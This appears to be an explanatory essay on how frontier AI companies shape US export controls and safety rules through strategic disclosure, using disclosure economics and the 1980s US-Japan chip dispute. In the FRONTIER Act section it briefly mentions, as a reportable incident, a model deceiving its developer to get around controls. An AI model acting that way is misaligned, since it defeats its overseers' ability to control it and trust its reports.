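# How frontier AI companies shape national security policy through strategic disclosure

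## Who decides on export controls and AI safety rules, and what the companies want from them

Strategic disclosure means choosing what true or unverified information to release, when and to whom, in order to influence a decision. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop some of the world's most capable AI models, routinely use it to influence governments. They publish warnings about their own models, report on rivals in China, brief officials in private and occasionally leak information. Much of this concerns American export controls, which determine which chips, machines and models foreigners may have, and American AI safety rules, which determine what developers must test, publish or report. The companies know far more than officials do about the facts relevant to both, and they make or lose money depending on what is decided. A self-interested claim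 can still be true, so whether it was accurate, whether it served the company and whether it changed policy are separate questions.

### How Washington makes an export control

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to supply listed goods, software or technology to foreign buyers or users. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on most commercial technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

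BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a technical description. An exporter checks whether its product fits a description and whether the destination requires a licence for that item. If both are true, the exporter applies for a licence, and the State Department, the Pentagon and the Energy Department can review the application alongside Commerce. The outcome then depends largely on the review policy BIS has announced. Applications nearly always fail under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome of "case-by-case" review depends on what the president and the officials in office at the time want.

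For AI chips, the technical description is mostly a performance threshold. BIS set broad thresholds in October 2022 and revised them a year later. Thresholds give designers a reason to build chips that fall just below them. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, made its H20 to comply with the Biden administration's limits, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The same list covers the machines that make chips, some of the most important of which come from the Netherlands and Japan. BIS claims jurisdiction over certain foreign products that depend on American technology, but in practice it also needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose their own rules.

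Other tools apply to a particular company. Commerce's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so names are much harder to remove than to add. BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which tells a single exporter that a particular product now needs a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer describes these letters as an informal tool and notes that Nvidia has received them about sales to China. BIS does not have to consult the public before sending one, and it can reverse its decision just as quickly.

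AI models are the newest addition to export controls. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are stored in a file that can be copied. American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a framework that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. In June 2026 Commerce imposed the first controls on foreign access to a frontier model, which covered two Anthropic models and lasted 18 days.

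Export controls are weaker in practice than on paper. BIS can fine violators and the Justice Department can prosecute them, but chips are small and valuable, and there are many resellers. Phenomenal World put the Chinese black market in AI chips at $1 billion. BIS relies on exporters to screen their own customers, so the first people to notice a suspicious order usually work for the company that would profit from filling it.

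Congress can also write export controls into law, and the president then cannot simply loosen them. The Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee handle this legislation. It usually goes into the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July, lawmakers moved three export control measures aimed at China into this year's bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval they needed before joining the final package (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's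 Blackwell for at least 18 months. Sales of the H200, which is one generation older, would still be reviewed case by case. Both chambers still had to vote on the package.

### Where the safety rules stand

No federal statute requires American companies to test frontier models before release. At the state level, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed related laws. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary federal review, in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the review is entirely voluntary, since companies that decline know the Commerce Department can respond with export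 controls.

Congress has several proposals but has not passed a law. In June a bipartisan group in the House released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In July the group introduced the part on the most advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no progress on the bill beyond its referral to two committees. By then, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

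The FRONTIER Act is worth some detail, because it is the fullest version of what a federal regime might look like. It sorts developers by size:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities, restrictions and risks when deploying it.
- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly outside audit of whether it follows that framework, and report catastrophic risks arising from its models, including risks from internal use.
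- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. The courts would probably have to decide whether Commerce could still send an "is informed" letter about the same model for another national security reason.

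The bill would also preempt, or override, state laws on the same matters. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, and the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State laws that protect minors, or that regulate how people and businesses use AI, would survive. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the administration's case for preemption to senators, saying that a "patchwork of state regulations is anti-innovation", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*.

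### Who gains and who loses

AI companies want different policies. A company that sells chips and a company that rents them to train models can disagree sharply about China while agreeing about state law. Publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have different concerns from developers of closed models. The entries below are mostly inferences from how each group makes money. "Limits on Chinese models" covers anything from a ban on government use to a ban on hosting them.

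| Group | Tighter chip controls | Limits on Chinese models | Federal preemption | Mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of closed models | Gain: Chinese rivals get less computing power. Lose if the rules also hamper their own data centres abroad | Gain: fewer cheap competitors | Gain: one set of rules, especially if it is lighter than the states' | Mixed: cost and delay, but smaller rivals find the cost harder to bear |
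| Publishers of open-weight models (American) | Gain a little, for the same reason | Mixed: less competition, but a precedent for restricting open weights | Gain | Lose most: they cannot recall a model that fails a later test |
| Chip designers | Lose sales, and may lose customers for good to Chinese suppliers | Small either way; lose if Chinese laboratories buy fewer chips | Small gain if AI companies expand faster | Small loss if it slows demand for computing |
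| Cloud providers | Mixed: lose some foreign business, gain customers who may rent chips but not buy them | Lose hosting income; gain if they sell rival models | Gain | Small loss, larger if they develop models too |
| Defence contractors | Gain: a slower rival military and a stronger case for spending | Gain: buyers turn to vetted American suppliers | Small | Mixed: slower access to new models, but an advantage for tested products |
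| Investors | Depends on holdings: bad for chip shares, good for stakes in American model developers | Good for stakes in American developers, bad for start-ups that build on cheap Chinese models | Gain, above all for start-ups without legal departments | Bad for small developers, milder for large ones |

The evidence is strongest for the chip designers' row. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. The evidence for the other rows is older. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy 2024), which draws on dozens of interviews, found that Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz strongly opposed controls on model weights, and that makers of chips and chipmaking equipment were sceptical of wider hardware controls. Winter-Levy calls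 some of this opposition self-serving, but also notes a broader argument behind it, that controls on American satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow and the same could happen with AI. The defence contractors' row is the most speculative.

Companies' interests are hardest to judge on mandatory testing. A rule that applied equally to every company would favour the largest, since a testing department costs about the same whether it serves a million customers or a billion. The tiers in the FRONTIER Act reduce that advantage because the heaviest duties fall only on the largest companies. An executive of a large company who supports testing may therefore be accepting a real cost or seeking an advantage over smaller rivals, depending on the bill.

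Several companies also appear in more than one row. Google develops closed models, publishes open-weight ones, designs chips, runs a cloud business and owns part of Anthropic. Nvidia designs chips, publishes open-weight models and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. It is not obvious which interest such a company's position reflects. Companies' public positions also change. In March 2025, when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World. By that autumn, executives were openly arguing for selling American technology around the world. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, accepted that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled" and then argued for exports.

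### What only the company can see

Officials can learn a good deal about chips without asking the manufacturer. A laboratory can buy one and measure it, and shipping records give some idea of where the rest went. Outsiders can learn much less about an AI model without the developer's help.

Before a release, developers measure whether a model can help someone write malicious software or build a weapon, often using a version without the usual safeguards. An outsider with an ordinary account uses a model that refuses many of the same requests, and may wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability. Developers also keep usage logs, which record who asked the model for what. These logs hold the best evidence of criminal misuse and of distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. The government generally sees them only if the company shares them or a court orders it to. Officials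 may not even know that a model still in development exists. Even the size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act depend on computing and spending figures from the developer's own records.

On some subjects, the government knows more than the companies. Intelligence agencies have their own sources on China, and government weapons scientists know which details are dangerous, which a company's staff may not. The Commerce Department also has a technical body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that tests models. The June draft in the House would establish the center permanently in law and have it oversee evaluations of both American and competitors' systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). No law yet requires developers to give the center unreleased models.

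The FRONTIER Act would narrow the gap but not close it. Companies could redact their public reports to protect trade secrets or security. The verification organisations would see everything unredacted, at any time, and would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. But each developer would choose and hire its own verifier. The bill's sponsors evidently saw this problem, since the bill would require verifiers to prove they are independent of the industry, and would have Congress's audit office report on their independence every year.

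Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the government would still depend on companies for much of its information, as two of the act's definitions show. Among the incidents developers would have to report is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside any test designed to provoke this. Only a developer that monitors its models closely would find such incidents, so a careless one would have a clean record. The act also defines precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Estimates of both would begin with the company that built the model and wants to sell it. If the Secretary suspended a model, the company could demand a speedy hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order even though the company held most of the evidence.

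## What strategic disclosure is, and why partial truth can mislead

Officials who depend on companies for their facts can make serious mistakes even if nobody lies to them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who produces a chart showing that one model has the lower lifetime cost, fuel included. The chart may be accurate, but the homeowner can't tell whether the salesman left other charts in the van.

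Strategic disclosure is a company's choice of what to tell a government, when to tell it, and whom to tell. Timing and audience matter as much as content. Researchers can scrutinize a test result published in a technical report, but a Senate aide who receives the same result the night before a vote has no time to check it. Accounting scholars study a similar practice, managers' discretion over what to tell investors, which Verrecchia's *Essays on Disclosure* calls discretionary disclosure.

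The motive, a wish to influence a decision, is the hardest part of the definition to observe. A workable test is whether the company would have released the same information, at the same time and to the same people, if no decision had been pending, though often only the company knows the answer. Strategic disclosure is not necessarily less honest than other disclosure. A company that warns a regulator of a real danger in the hope of getting a rule is disclosing strategically, and may also be helping the public.

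### Where the borders lie

Lying means asserting something the speaker believes to be false. Economists use the same narrow definition. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, counts a seller with a one-ounce diamond as truthful if he says that it weighs at least half an ounce, or if he says nothing. A hard case is an executive who tells a senator that a Chinese rival has probably copied her company's model, after deciding not to ask the engineers who could settle the matter. She isn't lying, because she believes the claim, but her preference for leaving it unverified makes this a fairly disreputable form of strategic disclosure.

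Ordinary transparency follows a rule or habit, regardless of whether the news is good or what officials are about to decide. Publishing the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires is ordinary transparency, but if a company chose to publish it on the morning Congress votes on overriding that law, the timing would be strategic.

Lobbying asks officials for a particular decision, while strategic disclosure tries to shape their beliefs about the facts. Companies often do both in one meeting. The two are hard to separate when a chief executive tells a governor that the next data centre will go to another state if a bill passes. This is a threat, but it's also information about the company's plans, and the chief executive has the power to make it true. Telling the governor about a real plan is strategic disclosure, but if someone invented the plan for the meeting, it's a lie, and the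 governor will rarely be able to tell.

Regulatory capture is an outcome in which regulation is steered to serve the regulated industry rather than the public, and disclosure is only one way to bring it about. A company might give truthful evidence that its models could help someone build a weapon, and legislators might respond by requiring tests that only the largest companies can afford. Even though the evidence is true, whether this is capture depends on whether the public needed the tests.

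### What officials can infer from silence

In 1981 two economists argued, separately, that a company with checkable evidence gains nothing by hiding it. Grossman's example is a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie, because anyone can open the box after buying it. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst consistent with the seller's words, so he may as well tell them everything.

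The same reasoning works for AI models. Suppose that safety scores run evenly from 0 to 100, that every company knows its own score, and that officials rate any silent company at the average of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, the rating is 50, so every company with a score above 50 publishes. The average of those still silent drops to 25, so every company above 25 publishes, and the average drops again to 12.5. Economists call this process unravelling, and it stops only at a company with a score of zero, which gains nothing by publishing.

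The result holds even if sellers face no competition and buyers have no past experience with them. Grossman asked whether a law that compels disclosure adds anything to a law against lying, and under his assumptions it does not. If those assumptions held for AI, companies would publish incident reports and safety frameworks without a law requiring them to.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game, and named a regulated firm and its regulator as one possible pair of players. He acknowledged that the result rests on strong assumptions, including that the buyer can verify both the product data and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom then considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the data. In that case, the salesman reports the most favourable items, as many as the buyer can take in. Similarly,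 an official with time to read only five of 200 test results would see the best five. She could infer that the other 195 are no better than the worst of those five, but not whether they are slightly worse or disastrous.

When a quality is too expensive to verify before a sale, Grossman argued, the seller can offer a warranty instead. A seller who can't prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down. Only a seller with something to hide would offer less than a full warranty, so buyers refuse anything less. An AI company could similarly accept liability for whatever damage its model does. That could work well for ordinary failures, but not for a catastrophe, because the damage would exceed what any company could pay.

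### When the company may have no evidence

Unravelling depends on officials knowing that the company has evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price but reveal no business secrets. In his model, managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, because investors cannot tell them apart from managers with no information. Smith's lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the general formula.

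In this version of the example, safety scores are still spread evenly from 0 to 100, but only half of firms have evidence of their score because the other half never ran the test. Officials give every silent firm the same rating, t. A firm with evidence publishes it if its score is above t and stays silent if its score is below.

Now count the silent firms out of every 100. Fifty have nothing to publish, and their true scores average 50. Of the fifty with evidence, a fraction t/100 scored below t, which makes 0.5t firms, with an average score of t/2. If officials are rating silent firms correctly, t has to equal the average of the whole silent group:

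t = (50 × 50 + 0.5t × t/2) ÷ (50 + 0.5t)

Multiplying out and dividing by 100 gives 0.0025t² + 0.5t − 25 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4.

So about 71 firms in every 100 stay silent. Fifty of them have no evidence, and 21 are hiding a bad result. The hiders' true scores average about 21, but officials estimate every silent firm's score at 41.4. A firm that scored 5 looks the same to them as a firm that never ran the test. Officials who intervene only when their estimate falls below 40 would leave both firms alone.

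The officials' ratings correctly average 50 across all 100 firms. But the firms without evidence, which deserve 50 on average, get an average of 41.4, while the firms with evidence get 58.6. In effect, firms that honestly don't know lose points to the firms that do. The ratings were presumably meant to identify the dangerous firms, but the officials can't pick them out.

The outcome depends heavily on how many firms really have no evidence:

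| Firms with no evidence | Rating of a silent firm (the cut-off) | Share of all firms that stay silent | Share of silent firms hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 48.7 | 95% | 5% |

If even 1% of firms have no result to disclose, the unravelling stops before it reaches the firms with the worst results. If 90% have none, a firm with a terrible result gets nearly an average rating by saying nothing, and only one silent firm in twenty is hiding a result.

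Officials also have to know what share of firms lack evidence. Suppose they believe it is half when the true figure is 10%. They rate silent firms at 41.4, and every firm with a worse result stays silent, so the silent firms' true average is about 27. A company therefore has a good reason to keep officials unsure whether it has run a test. A rule requiring firms to announce which tests they have run, without the results, could do a lot of good. Officials would then know which firms were withholding results, and in the model at least, the unravelling would start again.

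Smith notes that managers volunteer bad news more often than such models can explain, and suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later.

### Claims that nobody can check

Companies make many claims to officials without evidence, or without evidence they are willing to show. Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the speaker can credibly convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in, not the exact figure.

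Suppose a company knows how much Chinese laboratories depend on smuggled chips, measured on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. Officials want the strictness of controls to match that number. The company, which gains from tighter controls, wants them 10 points stricter. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the actual controls and the ones it wants.

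If officials took the company's number at face value, the company would add 10 to it. Officials would learn to subtract 10, the company would add 20, and the number would soon be uninformative. The company can still credibly send a coarser message, "below 30" or "above 30", and officials then set controls at the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. The dividing line is 30 because a company that knows the truth is 30 wants controls of 40, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no reason to prefer one message. If the truth is 20, it wants 30 and does better by reporting "below 30".

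If the company wanted controls only 2 points stricter than officials did, its statements could distinguish up to five ranges. If it wanted them 25 points stricter or more, officials would learn nothing from what it said. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally that the closer the two sides' preferences are, the more informative the talk can be.

A vague claim can therefore be more honest than a precise one. A company with a stake in the policy may be able to credibly say only that a problem is serious. If an official insists on a percentage, the company will provide one, but the number won't add any information.

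Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into models of cheap talk, where lying carries no direct penalty, and models where a speaker can withhold evidence but not falsify it. The paper studies the cases in between, where speakers can lie but face a penalty for it. Most of what AI companies tell governments probably belongs in this middle group. A false statement to Congress or to investors can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit, though a false hint to a reporter usually carries no penalty.

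### Choosing which test to run

A company can also mislead with a complete and honest report if it chose the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who decides what investigation to run and must report the full outcome. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. With a well-chosen investigation, the prosecutor gets her to convict 60% of all defendants, even though she is rational and knows how he chose the investigation.

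Suppose that 30 in every 100 AI models are safe, and that a regulator approves a model if it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. The regulator would approve no models without a test, and only the 30 safe ones with a perfect test. But suppose companies use a test that every safe model passes and that three in seven unsafe models also pass. Then 60 models pass, and half of them are safe. Since a model that passes is as likely to be safe as unsafe, the regulator approves all 60, including 30 unsafe ones, even though no one has falsified or withheld anything.

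In this example a fail is conclusive but a pass is weak evidence, because the company made the test just hard enough for a pass to persuade the regulator. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that the judge would benefit from even a little more information after a result that favours the prosecutor. The same is true of a regulator, so a modest independent check after a pass would help it more than the size of the check suggests.

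In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a sender such as the prosecutor has to commit to publishing whatever the test shows. An AI company that runs several tests in private and publishes only the flattering one has more freedom than that, so officials should trust its results less. Kamenica and Gentzkow also considered a lobbying group that funds research to sway a politician, and found that its best choice was either a fully revealing study or no study. They noted that real industry-funded research often seems to favor the industry. Possible reasons they gave include that the audience isn't fully rational and that sponsors can distort the results afterwards.

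### Rivals as a check

A regulator that can't design the test may still get the truth from the company's opponents. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that adding interested parties has an ambiguous effect in general on how much information is revealed. Whether competition reliably reveals at least as much as collusion depends on what evidence each party can produce. They credit Paul Milgrom and John Roberts with showing in 1986 that the full truth comes out if the evidence can be checked and, whatever the truth is, someone wants it known.

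A dispute over whether Chinese chips match American ones comes close to meeting that condition. If they match, a chip designer that wants to sell in China will be eager to prove it, and if they don't, a model developer that wants tighter controls will be eager to prove that. When interests are opposed, the official can mostly listen to both sides and doesn't have to be as shrewd as Grossman's apple buyer.

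*Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, by Wu and Ye, provides some experimental support. In it, people played the persuasion game. A single sender chose a noisy test, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predicted, and the receiver went along with it. When two competing senders revealed information in turn, they revealed more in total, and the first sender used the noisy test less.

### Where AI companies break the assumptions

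Publishing evidence can give away an AI company's trade secrets, and a full account of how a model helped someone design a weapon would help others do the same. Smith's notes cover a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost. If that cost is equivalent to 10 points on the safety scale, every company with a score below 20 stays silent, even if officials know that all of them have evidence. The cost in Verrecchia's model is the same for every company, but in AI it is probably highest for the worst results, because the most dangerous findings are the most dangerous to publish. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to stay silent about the cases officials most need to know about.

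Because so much of the evidence stays inside the company, officials cannot check a statement such as "our internal tests found", even though it sounds like evidence. The voluntary federal review lets officials test some claims, and the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would go further. Neither would help much with a company's claims about a laboratory in China.

Officials can be surer that evidence exists on some subjects than on others. The largest developers routinely test new models for dangerous abilities, so if one of them published nothing about a major release, officials could draw a fairly harsh conclusion, as in the top row of the table. With internal accidents or stolen model weights, a company may have noticed nothing, so officials can infer much less from silence. A company can also stay ignorant on purpose, because it decides how closely to monitor its own systems. Dye's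 model doesn't capture this choice, since it takes the share of firms without evidence as given.

Grossman's buyers also know which way the seller wants to mislead them, because a seller always wants the box to seem fuller. But an AI company may want investors to think its model is formidable, regulators to think it is safe, and Congress to think a Chinese rival has nearly caught up. Officials cannot apply the rule "assume the worst" until they have worked out what the worst is, and the same announcement may have been meant for all of these audiences.

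Rivalry between companies does least to expose partial truths where their interests align. On chip exports their interests conflict, so officials hear from both sides. But almost every part of the industry stands to gain from federal preemption of state AI laws, so a company with evidence that the state laws work well has little reason to disclose it. People who would like it published, such as state officials and campaigners, mostly don't have it. Even on exports, a chip designer that doubts a model developer's account of Chinese copying can't see the developer's logs, so it can tell officials about its doubts but has no evidence of its own to offer.

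## How American chipmakers made trade with Japan a security question, 1985 to 1996

American chipmakers complained to the US government in 1985 about Japanese prices and closed Japanese markets. Less than two years later, the Commerce Secretary opposed the sale of a struggling California chipmaker to a Japanese company on national security grounds. The industry led this campaign but was reluctant to join the later trade war with China, according to Bown's *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war*.

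*Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996) gives the fullest account. Douglas Irwin isn't neutral, since he worked in 1986–87 for the Council of Economic Advisers, whose economists doubted the industry's case. But he takes much of his inside detail from Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official who championed the industry, so the account has biases in both directions.

### The petition

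The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represented companies with opposing interests in chip prices. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) sold chips and gained from high prices, while IBM wanted low prices because it had to buy many chips beyond those it made for its own computers. The association had admitted IBM and other large computer makers in 1982 to gain influence in Washington, and after that it could not easily ask for anything that would raise chip prices.

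The chip market collapsed in 1985. The price of a common memory chip, the 256K DRAM, fell from $31 to $3 in little over a year. A government working group later attributed three-quarters of American chipmakers' lost revenue in 1985 to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share.

On 14 June 1985 the SIA filed a petition under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. Until then the US had used the law only against the policies of foreign governments, so the SIA had to blame the Japanese government and not just Japanese companies. An early draft asked for limits on Japanese imports if talks failed, but IBM objected and the SIA removed the request.

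The petition's main evidence was a set of pie charts showing that American companies had 83% of chip sales at home, 55% in Europe and 47% in other markets, but only 11% in Japan. By the SIA's own numbers, however, foreign companies had nearly 20% of the Japanese market if one excluded the chips that Japanese manufacturers made for themselves, as the American figures did. Government economists also pointed out that each country's producers might simply dominate their home market. The petition named no current Japanese policy that kept American chips out. It claimed at most that the figures, together with Japan's protectionist past, strongly suggested that "market barriers still exist".

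Even so, the charts apparently persuaded Secretary of State George Shultz, whose department usually defended Japan, after a California senator arranged for the SIA to show them to him.

Individual companies meanwhile accused Japanese producers of dumping, or selling abroad for less than a "fair" price based on the price at home or the cost of production. Micron, a small memory chipmaker outside the SIA, filed a case ten days after the petition. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed another in September, and in December the Commerce Department opened a third without a company complaint. In Micron's case, Commerce found an average dumping margin of about 21%. But the one Japanese company that supplied profit figures Commerce could check had made a profit of more than 8% on those chips, so the finding didn't show that anyone was selling at a loss.

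The industry could have made a defence argument from the start, because Section 232 of a 1962 trade law allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. Irwin reports that nobody seriously considered this, partly because selling more American chips in Japan had no obvious connection to American defence. The Pentagon was neutral because one faction there wanted cheap Japanese parts. The National Security Council opposed any trade action against Japan.

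### The agreement and the secret letter

American and Japanese negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986, with antidumping duties about to take effect. During the talks, SIA representatives often sat in the next room and told the American side what the industry could accept.

Under the agreement, Japanese companies would report their costs, and Commerce would use them to set a minimum American price for each company every quarter. Tokyo would monitor the prices of exports to other countries and encourage Japanese manufacturers to buy foreign chips. In a secret side letter, Japan recognized "the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign companies' share of the Japanese market would rise to slightly above 20% within five years.

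The Trade Representative's office withheld this letter even from other American agencies, although the *Financial Times* had already printed part of it. The secrecy let both governments deny that they had divided up a market. It hurt the American side more in the end, because officials came to treat the 20% as a promise but could not publish the text they relied on.

### From prices to defence

In December 1985 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study the military's dependence on foreign chips. It called for a group of industry consultants and stated that the subject didn't trigger the federal conflict-of-interest law. The consultants included Intel's vice-chairman Robert Noyce, who had helped found the SIA, and executives from Texas Instruments, Motorola, IBM and AT&T. Norman Augustine, the president of the defence contractor Martin Marietta, chaired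 the group.

The Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987) argues that losing commercial sales of chips such as computer memory to Japan would weaken the American military. The argument has several steps, all of which must hold. American forces needed better technology to beat larger Soviet ones, that advantage came mainly from electronics, and electronics depended on chips. To stay ahead in chips, a country had to make them in huge volumes, and only commercial customers bought enough to support that, since the military took less than 10% of the industry's output. American companies were losing those customers to Japan, so the technology would soon move abroad and American forces would depend on foreigners for it.

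The task force reported an alarming drop in independent American chipmakers' share of the DRAM market, from nearly 100% to less than 5% in slightly over a decade. It predicted that American forces would rely on foreign technology for critical capabilities "within the next decade". The evidence that they already did was weaker, since a survey of ten Air Force space systems found that only about 3% of their chip types came from foreign manufacturers.

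The task force also contradicted the industry's trade case. It judged that dumping was "probably not the predominant" cause of the American decline, and that Japan had succeeded mainly by setting a long-term goal and organising companies, government and universities around it. Disagreeing with the industry makes the diagnosis more credible, but the diagnosis also supported the task force's own proposal. If dumping wasn't the main problem, tariffs wouldn't reverse the decline, and the Pentagon would need to pay for a research consortium at about $200 million a year.

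The *New York Times* obtained the report before its release, according to Tech Monitor. The witness list for the U.S. Senate's 3 March 1987 hearing, *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry* (1987), included Augustine for the task force and Noyce for the SIA. A senator could easily have counted them as independent sources, although Noyce had advised the task force.

### Fairchild

The defence argument mattered most where trade law offered no help. By 1986 Fairchild Semiconductor, a Silicon Valley pioneer, was losing money, and its French-controlled owner, Schlumberger, was growing impatient. Fairchild's president, Donald Brooks, looked for a company to rescue it, and in October the Japanese computer company Fujitsu announced that it would buy 80% of the business for about $200 million.

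Eight days later, several rival executives met at National Semiconductor's offices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987). They included Noyce, National's Charles Sporck and LSI Logic's Wilfred Corrigan, who predicted that other Japanese companies would soon be buying American chipmakers too. They decided that the SIA would not officially campaign against the sale. But Brooks later told reporters that the sale's biggest opponents were his competitors, who kept raising national defence, and he named Noyce and Corrigan as the most outspoken, according to Tech Monitor. Brooks wanted the deal, so his account calls for some caution too.

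Pentagon lawyers searched for a legal way to block the sale of Fairchild and found none. Fairchild made 35–45% of its sales to defence contractors, but it was not the only supplier to any of them and did no classified work directly. One official called the national security issue "a red herring".

A better argument against selling Fairchild to Fujitsu concerned Cray, the leading maker of supercomputers, which bought an essential type of chip from both companies. After the sale, Cray would have depended on Fujitsu, which made supercomputers of its own and might have kept the best chips for itself. This worried the National Security Agency, which relied on Cray's machines.

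On 11 March 1987 Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige told reporters that he opposed the sale of Fairchild to Fujitsu. He also complained that Japan refused to buy American supercomputers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US says it will get tough with Japan on trade*, so the motive was at least partly commercial. Schlumberger and Fujitsu called off the sale five days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled* (1987) quotes a Schlumberger spokesman as saying that the government had had "no legal avenues" to stop it. National Semiconductor, which had hosted the October meeting, then bought Fairchild for about half of what Fujitsu had offered.

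In 1988, Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which gave the president the missing legal power to block foreign takeovers. *Fairchild and Fujitsu Confront National Security*, by Navarro, Ramirez and Ryan, discusses the amendment alongside the Fairchild case. To block a takeover, the president must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and that other laws are inadequate, according to the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Proposed Foreign Acquisition*.

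### Tariffs and Sematech

On 27 March 1987 President Reagan announced 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers, televisions and power tools. Of that, $165 million was for the lack of progress on market share and $135 million was for continued dumping in other countries. The CIA had lured sales agents for the Japanese chipmaker Oki into selling below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American negotiators presented the invoices as evidence of dumping that the Japanese side could check.

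The case on market share was weaker. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market had risen only from 8.5% before the agreement to 8.6% in the second half of 1986, but the target was five years away, and the agreement called only for "gradual and steady" improvement.

Japanese companies lobbied too. They and their trade association spent $3.8 million on the chip dispute in the United States between 1985 and 1987, mostly on lawyers. After the tariff hearings, Fujitsu America (1987) wrote to thank a former governor of Oregon, whose testimony it considered instrumental in keeping some products off the final list.

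In 1987, fourteen American companies formed Sematech, a consortium to develop better manufacturing methods. The Pentagon contributed $100 million a year, half of what the task force had recommended.

### Who paid

The companies that bought chips had not blocked the agreement. Their main trade body, the American Electronics Association, also had many chipmakers as members and had written in support of the 1985 petition. The SIA had consulted the association in advance, and its chip-buying members did not foresee an outcome that could hurt them.

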